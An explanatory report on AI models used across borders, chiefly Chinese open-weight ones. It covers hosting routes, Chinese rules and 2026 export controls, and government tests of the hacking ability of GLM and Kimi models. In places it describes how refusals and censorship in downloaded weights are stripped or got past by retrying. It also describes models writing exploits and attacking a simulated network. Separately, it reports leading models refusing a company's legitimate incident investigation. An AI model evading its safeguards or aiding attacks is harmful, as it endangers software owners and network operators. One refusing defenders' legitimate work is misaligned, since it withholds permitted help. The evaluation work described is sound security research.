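# AI models that cross borders: whether weak safety rules and consumer protections make them riskier, and how governments treat them

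## What is a cross-border AI model, and what would make its risks distinct?

A cross-border AI model is a model developed in one country and used in another. A student in Nairobi who opens ChatGPT is using one, and so is a software firm in Texas that runs Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba on its own machines. Only a few countries produce leading models, so most of the world relies largely on imported advanced AI.

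An AI model consists of weights, the numbers it learned in training, which determine its output. Some developers publish the weights, and anyone can then download, run and alter these open-weight models. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and outsiders can use the model only through the developer's service or an approved cloud. Leading American companies have mostly kept their strongest models closed, while most leading Chinese developers publish theirs, so the current debate about imported AI is largely about Chinese models.

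More than a dozen Chinese organisations release powerful models openly, according to *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025). They include large technology companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, start-ups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and Z.ai (which makes GLM), and some university laboratories. Commercial motives explain much of the openness. Alibaba runs a cloud business and hopes that developers who adopt its Qwen models will rent its servers. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large cloud business and work through partners. The Chinese government has encouraged open release, mainly by creating favourable conditions, and DeepSeek appears to have risen with little or no direct state support.

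Critics often say that these models come without governance or consumer protections. This criticism combines several complaints and leaves unclear whether the problem is foreign origin, open release or a careless developer. The answer depends a good deal on how the model reached its user.

### Four routes to a user abroad

| Route | Who holds the users' data | Who can change or withdraw the model | Whom a local regulator can reach |
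|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted app | The foreign developer | The foreign developer | The developer, if it has a local presence; otherwise app stores and network operators |
| Paid programming interface | The local business and the foreign host | The foreign host | The local business |
| Downloaded weights | The user, or the cloud that the user rents | The user | The user and any domestic cloud |
| Derivative model inside a product | The product's maker and its host | The product's maker | The product's maker, if it is local |

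The developer of a hosted app receives every prompt and uploaded file. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that when the app belongs to DeepSeek or Alibaba, the data may physically travel to China, where the government or a competitor might gain access to them by legal or extralegal means. The developer can also replace the model overnight or close the service, and users abroad have no say in either decision.

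A programming interface, or API, lets one company's software send requests to a model on another company's servers. A Spanish travel agency might use one to build its customer-service assistant on a model hosted abroad. Both the agency and the host would then handle customers' messages, but the agency has legal obligations in Spain, and a Spanish authority could fine it if it broke them. The host may not be the model's developer, or even be in the developer's country. OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers models from dozens of laboratories through a single API, often has several hosting companies competing to serve the same model. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) puts the number of hosting companies at 131, up from 78 a year earlier. A firm that uses a DeepSeek model through OpenRouter may therefore not be sending its data to China.

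Users who download a model's weights can run it on their own computer or a rented one. No data return to the developer, and the developer can neither alter nor retire the copy. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's AI testing body, lists this among the benefits of open weights. It also creates their main danger, because nobody can recall a harmful copy. The developer can still set conditions through the licence. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 requires attribution from any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. But licences have been loosening. DeepSeek restricted large-scale commercial use of its V3 model in December 2024, then released R1 a month later on terms that allow almost any use.

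A model with open weights may still be hosted by a foreign company. Huawei markets DeepSeek models as part of its cloud service in South Africa. If a South African company buys them there, a foreign firm holds its data, much as it would if the company used a foreign firm's app.

A derivative model is made by altering or further training another developer's weights. Singapore's national AI programme, for example, chose Qwen3 as the base for its flagship language model. The maker of a derivative decides which version to use and is responsible for the product, and the original developer has no technical means of withdrawing the underlying weights. Customers may never learn who developed those weights, and regulators may struggle to trace them. The practice is common even in the United States. Most of the American open models with more than 100 billion parameters (individual weights) released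 in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations or conversions of Chinese models, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), the Chinese financial outlet 华尔街见闻's account of a study by Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models.

### The same weights on two servers

The route also determines which safeguards apply. Developers train model-level safeguards into the weights, typically as a tendency to refuse harmful requests. System-level safeguards surround a hosted model and include filters that screen prompts and answers, monitoring for suspicious patterns, account checks and bans. They require someone to control access, so a developer cannot impose them on people who have downloaded the weights. Refusal training remains in the downloaded weights, but AISI says that anyone who has them can often reverse it easily.

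Suppose a law firm in Lyon chooses DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model from 2026, to summarise client letters. If the firm uses DeepSeek's own service, the letters go to a server in China, where DeepSeek can store them and the Chinese authorities can ask for them. DeepSeek can also screen what the firm's staff type, close an abusive account, or fix a weakness for every customer at once.

If the firm installs the same weights on its own server, the letters stay in Lyon, as does everything else, including any misuse. An employee who asks for help breaking into a rival's network now faces only the refusals that DeepSeek trained into the model, unless the firm has built its own filters. Those refusals are weak. When AISI tested V4-Pro on hacking exercises, the model occasionally declined, mostly on tasks that involved taking software apart to see how it works, and the testers got past this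 by trying a few more times.

The weights are identical in the two cases, so any difference comes from the hosting. Moving the model to Lyon ends the exposure of client data to China, but it also ends DeepSeek's ability to police misuse. Anything built into the weights remains. Chinese content rules influence how developers select training data and tune their models, and Meinhardt and colleagues expect some of that influence to reach users abroad, although investigators have found the resulting censorship fairly easy to remove. A deliberate backdoor would also survive the move, though as of December 2025 Meinhardt and colleagues knew of no verified case in an advanced AI system. They conclude that outcomes depend on who controls the hardware and software that turn a model into a service. Some go further and argue that the law should focus more on who owns the server than on where the model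 came from.

### Four complaints in one phrase

"Without governance or consumer protections" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the rest.

It can mean that the developer has published no safety testing, which is fairly easy to check. The four Chinese model families that Meinhardt and colleagues profiled differ on this. Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K2 has a section on safety evaluations, and DeepSeek followed its first paper on R1 with a peer-reviewed version that contains a twelve-page safety report. For Qwen3 and GLM-4.5, Meinhardt and colleagues list technical reports with detailed benchmark results and mention no safety section. A developer may test without publishing the results, so outsiders can't tell whether a developer that published nothing did any testing.

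Weak safety can mean that a model behaves badly because its safeguards are weak. A model with a long safety report may still be poor at refusing harmful requests, so testers have to attack it to find out. They also have to say whether they attacked the bare weights or the hosted service.

The complaint may instead be that the developer has no legal presence where its users live, such as an office, a representative or assets that a court could seize. This problem does not depend on how good the model is. A company with a Dublin subsidiary, for example, avoids it in Ireland even if its model is poor.

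Weak protection can also mean that users have no privacy rights and no redress. This depends as much on the law where the user lives as on the developer. Users of a domestic chatbot are just as exposed if their country's privacy law is weak, and even strong privacy rights may be unenforceable against a company overseas. The concern also applies mainly to hosted services. The law firm in Lyon does not need DeepSeek's privacy policy if it runs the model on its own hardware, though it may still want someone to sue if the model proves defective.

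### A test for foreign risk

AI models differ both in their country of origin and in whether their weights are open. Much public argument compares a Chinese open-weight model with an American closed one and attributes the difference to China, even though both factors vary. A two-by-two table separates them from the standpoint of a user in the United States.

| | Open weights | Closed |
|---|---|---|
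| Domestic | OpenAI's gpt-oss, Nvidia's Nemotron | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude |
| Foreign | Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM; France's Mistral Large 3 | Baidu's Ernie before mid-2025, when Baidu began to publish weights |

The usual comparison runs diagonally across the table, from bottom left to top right, so it changes both origin and openness. The effect of foreign origin has to be measured within a column, and the effect of open release within a row. The models compared also need to match in capability, because a stronger model can do more damage even if it refuses more often, and in how carefully their developers tested and safeguarded them. A risk is distinct to foreign models only if it persists when openness, capability and developer care are equal.

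Criminals can strip the refusals out of Qwen, a Chinese model, but they can do the same to the American model gpt-oss, so that risk comes from open release rather than foreign origin. Foreign origin does matter when a hosted app's home government can demand users' data. A domestic app exposes its users to their own government, which is answerable to them in a way that a foreign one is not, and even a careful developer cannot cancel a lawful order from its home state. This risk is not limited to Chinese apps, since a French user of an American chatbot also faces a version of it. How serious each version is depends on what each state's law allows.

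Matched pairs of models have been hard to find. Meinhardt and colleagues counted 22 releases from five Chinese laboratories that ranked above the best American open model in December 2025 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous answers, so there was scarcely an American open model of equal strength. The supply has improved since. Thinking Machines, Meta, Nvidia, Mistral and Reflection all released notable open models in the autumn of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news portal's summary of Hugging Face's latest survey. Matching open models with closed ones is still awkward because the performance gap depends on the task. The same survey puts leading open models two to five months behind closed ones overall, but on a test of scientific work DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% and GPT-6 Astra 63%.

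If a country's laws and habits make its developers less careful, then comparing foreign and domestic models built with equal care will understate the effect of foreign origin. This objection is fair, but it matters more to a buyer who knows only which country a model comes from than to a government writing rules. A government can require testing directly, which would catch careless domestic developers and spare careful foreign ones.

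It is also not always clear which models belong in the foreign row. An American developer's model built on Qwen has a domestic maker but mostly Chinese weights. Hugging Face (2026) found that about half of all downloads from its site were of models from individuals or scattered groups with no clear home country. Regulators may have more trouble finding these developers than finding Alibaba.

Outside the United States, American models are foreign too and belong in the bottom row. Of the 1,845 models that accounts based in South Korea published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026, 49.3% derived from Chinese models, 35.9% from American and 14.9% from Korean ones, so about 85% were built on foreign models. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports these figures from a Korean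 think tank. In 2023, 79.5% had an American base and only 1.2% a Chinese one, so Korean developers' reliance on foreign weights predates their reliance on Chinese weights.

### How widely Chinese open-weight models have spread

Chinese open models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracks about 1,500 of the main open language models on Hugging Face, counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models and 723 million of American ones by March 2026. Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 942 million of the Chinese total. Chinese models were also the base for 70% of the new derivatives that developers uploaded in February 2026. Downloads seem to have grown steeply since then. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Alibaba's models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, while Google's had 418 million and Meta's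 had 227 million for the year so far.

Price is a large part of the explanation. Luong (2026) notes in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission on China, that Chinese laboratories charge far less than their competitors for high-end products. In one software-engineering test that 凤凰网 cites, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 solved 69% of the tasks at an average cost of $3.99 each, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 70% at $13.41.

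The direction of these figures is solid, but their size depends heavily on who counts and how. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) assembled the weekly download history of 851,000 models, and two very different Chinese shares from that work now circulate. Chinese developers had 17.1% of all Hugging Face downloads in the year to August 2025, and American developers had 15.8%. Among models in their first year after release, China had 44.2% and the United States 27.9%, according to a table that The Decoder reproduced. Counts of Qwen derivatives also differ. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 in August 2026, while Hugging Face's survey three months later reported over 170,000.

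Download counts are also a poor measure of how many people use a model. Lambert and Brand explain that Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files, so automated software tests that repeatedly fetch a small model inflate its total, while a company that downloads a large model once and serves it to a million customers adds only one download. As a result, small models dominate the counts, although fears of serious misuse concern large ones. 华尔街见闻 reports that among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion parameters (small enough for a phone) make up 83% of all downloads to date, and those with more than 100 billion make up 1%.

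Usage data reflect real work more closely but cover less of it. In the week to 22 November 2026, six of the nine busiest models on OpenRouter were Chinese, and they processed 111 trillion tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) against 19 trillion for the three American ones, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. These figures exclude developers' own apps and APIs, other clouds, and models on private machines. Token counts also don't show how many people use a model, since automated agents sent 79% of tokens in November, rereading their own work as they went. But closed models still take nearly three-quarters of spending on the platform, OpenRouter reports.

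Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that 79% of the developers it surveyed used open models and 71% used closed ones, but that open models reached finished products less often, by 12 percentage points. None of these sources records how many people outside China use a Chinese model through a server in China and how many use one through a machine elsewhere, so they don't show how many of these users have data at risk.

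## What rules and safety practices apply to Chinese models before they leave China?

Chinese companies that offer chatbots to the public in China must follow some of the most detailed AI rules in the world. But until October 2026, those rules put almost no limits on the same companies publishing their models' weights for people elsewhere to use.

### The 2023 measures

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Providers are responsible for the content their services produce, and must obtain training data lawfully, protect what users type and handle complaints. Content must uphold "core socialist values", and banned material includes calls to overthrow the state, pornography and harmful false information.

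If a service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice this covers most public chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

The assessment is largely a test of the model's answers. A technical standard issued in February 2024, which became a national standard the following year, lists 31 risks and explains how to test for them. Under the 2024 version, a developer writes at least 2,000 questions covering all the risks and tests the model on a random 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The developer also needs a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of a sample. To discourage blanket refusals, the developer also needs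 a bank of acceptable questions on subjects such as Chinese politics, history and culture, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those.

Nearly all of the 31 risks concern political content, discrimination, unfair business practices or the rights of individuals. The 2024 standard also urges developers to watch for models that could help people write malware or make biological or chemical weapons, but it sets no pass mark for either. A model could therefore pass every test and still be very good at breaking into computers.

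### Where the measures stop

The measures exempt companies and laboratories that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Moonshot has to comply if it runs a Kimi chatbot for people in Shanghai, but not if it uploads Kimi's weights to Hugging Face and a firm in São Paulo installs them for Brazilian customers. The measures also do not cover an app that a Chinese company offers only outside mainland China.

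In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) calls China's rules for domestically hosted services unusually well developed, especially for censorship and monitoring. People who download the weights abroad may get some of the censorship, but not the monitoring or complaint channels, which are part of the hosted service.

Later domestic rules have mostly kept to this boundary. Since September 2025, online services in China have had to label AI-generated content, visibly and in the file's metadata. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to supporting AI research and improving risk monitoring but does not create a testing scheme for published weights.

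The Supreme People's Court has since issued an opinion on AI liability. The court takes a fault-based approach to generative AI software, so a provider is not liable merely because its product caused harm (Yablonskaya, 2026, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*). According to the official commentary, developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. This may make companies more cautious, but it is enforced through lawsuits after harm occurs and does not require anyone to test a model before publishing it.

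### What Chinese companies have promised

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a set of Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments in December 2024. An industry alliance and a think tank, both linked to the Chinese industry ministry, organised them. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares the text with the Seoul Commitments, which 16 companies from around the world signed at a summit in May 2024. The two texts are similar, and in places identical. In both, companies promise to attack their own models in search of severe risks (known as red-teaming), to be open about what the models can and cannot do, and to set up internal structures for safety. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul, although the organisers had approached others.

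The commitments differ on dangerous capabilities. The Seoul signatories promised to set red lines and to plan what they would do if a model reached one. The Chinese commitments have more on data and infrastructure security and include a line on safety measures for open-source projects, but red lines are not their focus. A Chinese signatory could therefore meet its commitments without deciding what would make a model too dangerous to publish.

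Neither set of commitments is law, but Singer thinks the Chinese ones matter because of the ministry behind them. Working groups from the same alliance drew up an industry pledge in 2019 and 2020, and their recommendations later became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

### What developers publish

A safety framework describes how a developer will decide whether a model is safe to release. A system card, or model card, reports on one model and may include the results of its safety tests. METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies in 2025. They included OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia, all of which have released open-weight models. None of the large Chinese model companies was on the list, nor was France's Mistral, which had signed the Seoul commitments. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a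 state-backed institute that also publishes weights, did issue a framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025.

A developer's framework can add tests like those OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. Before publishing the weights in August 2025, OpenAI trained versions of the larger model to be as dangerous as it could make them in biology and hacking, then tested them. Even these versions fell below the framework's threshold for high risk. This is a sensible way to test an open-weight model, since people who download it can also train it to be more dangerous.

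Chinese developers vary in how much safety information they publish. DeepSeek and Moonshot have released safety results for some models (see the previous section). Z.ai's Hugging Face page for its flagship model, *GLM-5.3*, lists scores on 16 capability benchmarks but no safety results, although three of those benchmarks measure hacking skill.

The best-known attempt to grade developers is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. For the December 2025 edition, the institute gathered evidence on 35 indicators from public documents and a company questionnaire, and a panel of eight experts awarded the grades. Anthropic and OpenAI got C+ and Google DeepMind got C. xAI, Meta, Z.ai and DeepSeek got D, and Alibaba Cloud got D−.

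The three best grades went to American companies that keep their strongest models closed. Meta, then the main American developer of open models, got the same grade as Z.ai and DeepSeek. Comparing those two Chinese companies with Meta, rather than with the top three, is closer to a fair test of whether foreign origin matters, and it shows almost no gap. xAI, whose leading models were closed, got a D, which shows how much care varies within a single country. Eight companies are too few to prove much either way.

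The index also favors American companies, because it gives credit for published policies and voluntary disclosure, which are more common among them. The institute acknowledged in an earlier edition that such self-governance is less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, partly because China already regulates AI by law. A company that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing will score badly, and a company can score well for a framework that it later breaks. The index grades companies rather than individual models, so a buyer cannot use the grades to tell whether a particular set of weights is safe. The grades also predate the models that Chinese developers released in 2026.

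### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 is the clearest case so far of a Chinese developer holding back weights for safety reasons.

Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws in software by letting it practise in controlled environments. According to the model card, its hacking skill "developed faster than we expected". It improved most at turning flaws into working attacks, more than doubling the scores of its predecessor, GLM-5.2.

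Z.ai launched the model on 14 August as a hosted service. Customers could pay to use it through a coding subscription or an API, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Z.ai planned to release the weights about two weeks later. In the meantime, it would test the model, strengthen its safeguards and give selected security partners access in controlled environments through a tiered programme, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source software for bugs on behalf of the people who maintain it.

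By 6 September anyone could download GLM-5.3's weights. The model's page lists about 410,000 downloads in a month, 37 compressed versions, which need less memory to run, and three models that other developers made by training GLM-5.3 further.

During a delay like this, security partners can run the model on important software and report the flaws they find before attackers have an unrestricted copy. Z.ai said its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. The developer can also watch how customers misuse the hosted service, improve the model's refusals and, if the results are bad enough, cancel the release.

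Two weeks is a short time to repair software, however. Security researchers who report a flaw privately often give the software's maker 90 days to fix it, and many organisations take even longer to install the fix. Better refusals may not last either, since Z.ai conceded that it could not control how others modified or used the model after release.

Z.ai also announced the length of the delay before the evaluation was complete, so the delay looks more like a head start for defenders than a test the model could fail. OpenAI and Anthropic instead required organisations to register to use their strongest hacking models, and set no end date for the restriction. This keeps the developer in control but shuts out defenders who do not qualify. Hugging Face had a related problem when it investigated a break-in to its own systems. Axios reports that it got refusals from leading American models, so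 it used GLM-5.2.

The delay was also narrow. While Z.ai was still withholding the flagship, it published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model with 320 billion parameters. People had already used Flash on OpenRouter and other platforms, where Z.ai had offered it anonymously as Ox Alpha. GLM-5.3 itself has the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public, and all its improvement over GLM-5.2 came from further training. A well-funded group with suitable training tasks might have been able to reproduce some of that improvement without waiting for Z.ai.

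The 2023 measures did not require Z.ai to wait, and another Chinese developer could have published an equally capable model on the first day.

### Beijing's plans for export limits

Webster points out that the Chinese government can stop such releases. By August 2026 it had allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so officials evidently did not consider the risk unacceptable. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, describes open release as a way for China to offset American limits on advanced chips, because developers around the world help improve the models. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source and openness" and for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster takes this as a sign that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness and control.

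By then, officials had begun to discuss restrictions. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* says the commerce ministry led closed-door talks in June 2026. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Reuters reported on the talks on 7 July, weeks after the United States had blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5. According to risk-analysis firm RANE's (2026) summary of the Reuters report, officials were considering export limits or licences for advanced models, possibly both open and closed. They also discussed making it a national-security offence to steal or leak a Chinese company's model technology.

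The Financial Times then reported on 21 July that the ministry was consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026). None of this was yet a rule. Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) of the South China Morning Post that Beijing might decide the most capable models are too dangerous to release, especially in open form.

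On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and science ministry formally proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The public had until 15 November to comment. A rule announced with the draft took effect at once and lasts until the final catalogue does. It requires exporters to register before they send any of the listed technologies abroad and to state the recipient, the destination country, the intended use and the expected value of the deal. Technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers is exempt.

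The catalogue lists prohibited technologies, which companies may not export under any circumstances, and restricted ones, which they may export only subject to conditions, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated the 2025 version. The draft would prohibit exports of AI that generates and mutates malicious code, and restrict exports of AI that helps people find software vulnerabilities. It would also ban exports of large models trained on what China classes as "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026), an article on the news site ChinaTechNews.

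A company that wanted to publish restricted AI technology as open source would qualify for an automatic licence, which China's commerce ministry described as nearly immediate, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua. The ministry also explained which business models would count as technology exports. The table compares its answers with the scope of the 2023 measures.

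| What a Chinese developer does | 2023 measures | October 2026 draft, for restricted AI technology |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a chatbot for the public in China | Apply | Not an export |
| Offers an app or API to users abroad | Do not apply | Does not count as a technology export |
| Publishes weights for anyone to download | Do not apply to the publication itself | Automatic licence |
| Installs a model on its own cloud servers abroad | Do not apply if it serves only foreign users | Automatic licence available |
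| Installs a model on a customer's servers abroad | Do not apply if it serves only foreign users | Counts as an export, so the developer needs a licence |

Under the draft, a developer could publish restricted technology worldwide more easily than it could install it for one foreign customer. The draft would also leave hosted access free of export control, even though that is the route that sends foreign users' data to China. These choices make sense if the aim is to protect Chinese technology and security while Chinese companies keep growing abroad. The safety of foreign users is mostly a side effect, though AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the ministry also wants to prevent misuse, including attacks on critical infrastructure by AI systems that write their own malware.

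Early signs suggest that registration is not a major obstacle. Within a week, a social-media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration and could continue to release open models and license them abroad (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). Neither company had confirmed this when Reuters asked.

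The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column, argues that Beijing is still letting open models leave China while showing that it can stop them. If Beijing stopped them, weights already abroad would keep working, but the businesses that rely on them might not get newer models. Gradient Flow advises companies whose products depend on a Chinese open model to have a backup provider.

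## Do foreign open-weight models make serious misuse easier?

Foreign open-weight models have almost certainly made hacking easier. The best evidence comes from tests that governments and companies ran on three Chinese models between July and October 2026. There is much less evidence about biological weapons, partly because testers can't safely check whether a model's advice would produce a dangerous pathogen. They can test a model's hacking attack by running it against a copy of real software.

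### GLM-5.2

Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June 2026. Three weeks later, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, reported in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release. It was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier.

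One of the main tests was ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. Each of its 41 tasks uses a known security flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a version of V8 that contains the flaw, along with the patch that fixes it, and tries to write an exploit (code that turns the flaw into an attack). The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code they choose on the target. Lesser results, such as crashing the program, earn partial credit. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available credit, Opus 4.8 earned 38.1%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 earned 40.7%, and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected defenders, earned 57.2%.

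CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious requests, and that publicly known jailbreaks did little to change that. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten of the ExploitBench tasks. People who secure software also write exploits as part of their routine work, so it is hard to train a model to refuse attackers without also refusing defenders.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct, so the result doesn't show that the model could help a novice make a weapon.

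CAISI also tested refusals under different conditions for GLM-5.2 and the American models. It ran GLM-5.2's bare weights on its own servers, so the only safeguards were those built into the model. It reached the American models through cloud services with their filters switched on, which added system-level safeguards to the models' own.

CAISI's capability tests suggest that much of the protection on the American models comes from the systems around them, such as filters. CAISI tested versions of these models with system-level safeguards switched off and refusal training left in place. Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still wrote exploits well enough to beat GLM-5.2 comfortably, so their refusal training can't have been much of an obstacle either. An American company that published its weights would lose the system-level safeguards too.

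### CAISI's 400-point scale

CAISI combines its results into a single score for each model, using a method based on item response theory, which comes from educational testing. The method estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, based on which models solved which tasks. CAISI can therefore compare models that took somewhat different tests.

On this scale, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, or p/(1 − p), and a lead of d points multiplies them by 10^(d/400). If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, its odds are 1, so a model 400 points ahead has odds of 10, which is a chance of 10/11, or about 91%. A model 200 points ahead has a chance of about 76%.

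The same lead can look large or small depending on how hard the task is. If the weaker model has a 10% chance of success, a model 400 points ahead has about a 53% chance. If the weaker model has a 90% chance, the stronger one has about a 99% chance.

Ten times the odds of success could mean far more than ten times the danger for some attacks, because the attacker has to complete many steps in a row. In an attack with ten independent steps and no retries, a model with a 50% chance of success at each step would complete the attack about once in a thousand attempts, while a model with a 91% chance would complete it nearly four times in ten. In practice, attackers can retry failed steps, which helps the weaker model, and defenders can interrupt attacks, which hurts both models.

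### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American testing bodies examined the model in the meantime and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% two weeks earlier, so a gap of two or three points on this test may mean very little. The difference between Kimi K3 and the leading closed models was much larger. Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models achieved it in 20 on average.

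The two agencies also had Kimi K3 attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17, and the most capable American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models had completed it in six and seven out of ten.

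If the true success rate is one in ten, an attacker who runs the model ten times has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. But one success in ten attempts is too little evidence to estimate the rate precisely, and repeated attempts are riskier on a real network, where a failed attack may alert the defenders. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Its designers had also built in a route to the target, and the model started with access to the network. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access and told it to attack. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

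Moonshot posted the model's weights to Hugging Face on 27 July, according to the news site Forkast. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many to run on an ordinary desktop computer, so anyone who wants to misuse it privately needs to rent, buy or steal a lot of computing power.

### GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 was a much bigger step. In August, Z.ai reported that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find security flaws and confirm that they are real. The closed Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. GLM-5.3 was behind at turning flaws into attacks, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench against 78.0% for Mythos 5, as Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters.

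CAISI published its own assessment on 17 September and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. GLM-5.3 scored about 9.8 out of 16 (61%) on ExploitBench. Japan's AI Safety Institute also tested the model and came close to the opposite conclusion, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

In the institute's first run, GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 out of 16, well below GLM-5.2's 2.80. Staff found from the logs that GLM-5.3 had not called the grading tool in 32 of the 41 tasks, so it had received no credit for any exploits it might have written in them. After they changed three settings in the test software and ran both models again, GLM-5.3 scored 8.34 and GLM-5.2 scored 3.37. In this second run, GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution in seven tasks. The institute estimated that running all 41 tasks would cost about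 $679 at commercial prices, or less than $17 per task.

The table shows the ExploitBench scores from the government testers.

| Model | Weights | CAISI, alone or with AISI | Japan's AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21% (24% in the joint test) | 21% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32% | Not in this comparison |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | About 61%, best of three attempts | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38% | 33% |
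| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 41% | Not in this comparison |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57% | Not in this comparison |

CAISI gave GLM-5.3 three attempts at each task and counted the best, while the Japanese institute generally allowed one. The 61% therefore doesn't prove that GLM-5.3 is better than Mythos Preview. But both testers found GLM-5.3 far ahead of GLM-5.2, and it also scored higher than Opus 4.8 in the Japanese tests.

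These tests cover known flaws in one piece of software. 日本時事新聞 reports three warnings from the Japanese institute. First, a real browser has further defences around V8, so an exploit that works in the test may not let an attacker take over a computer. Second, the model may have seen published analyses of the flaws, or even exploits for them, during training. Third, the grading tool confirms that the submitted code achieved a result, but not that it used the flaw the task was about. The institute, whose own first run produced a misleadingly low score, also warned that a low score does not prove a model is safe, since attackers can give an open-weight model better tools and more information.

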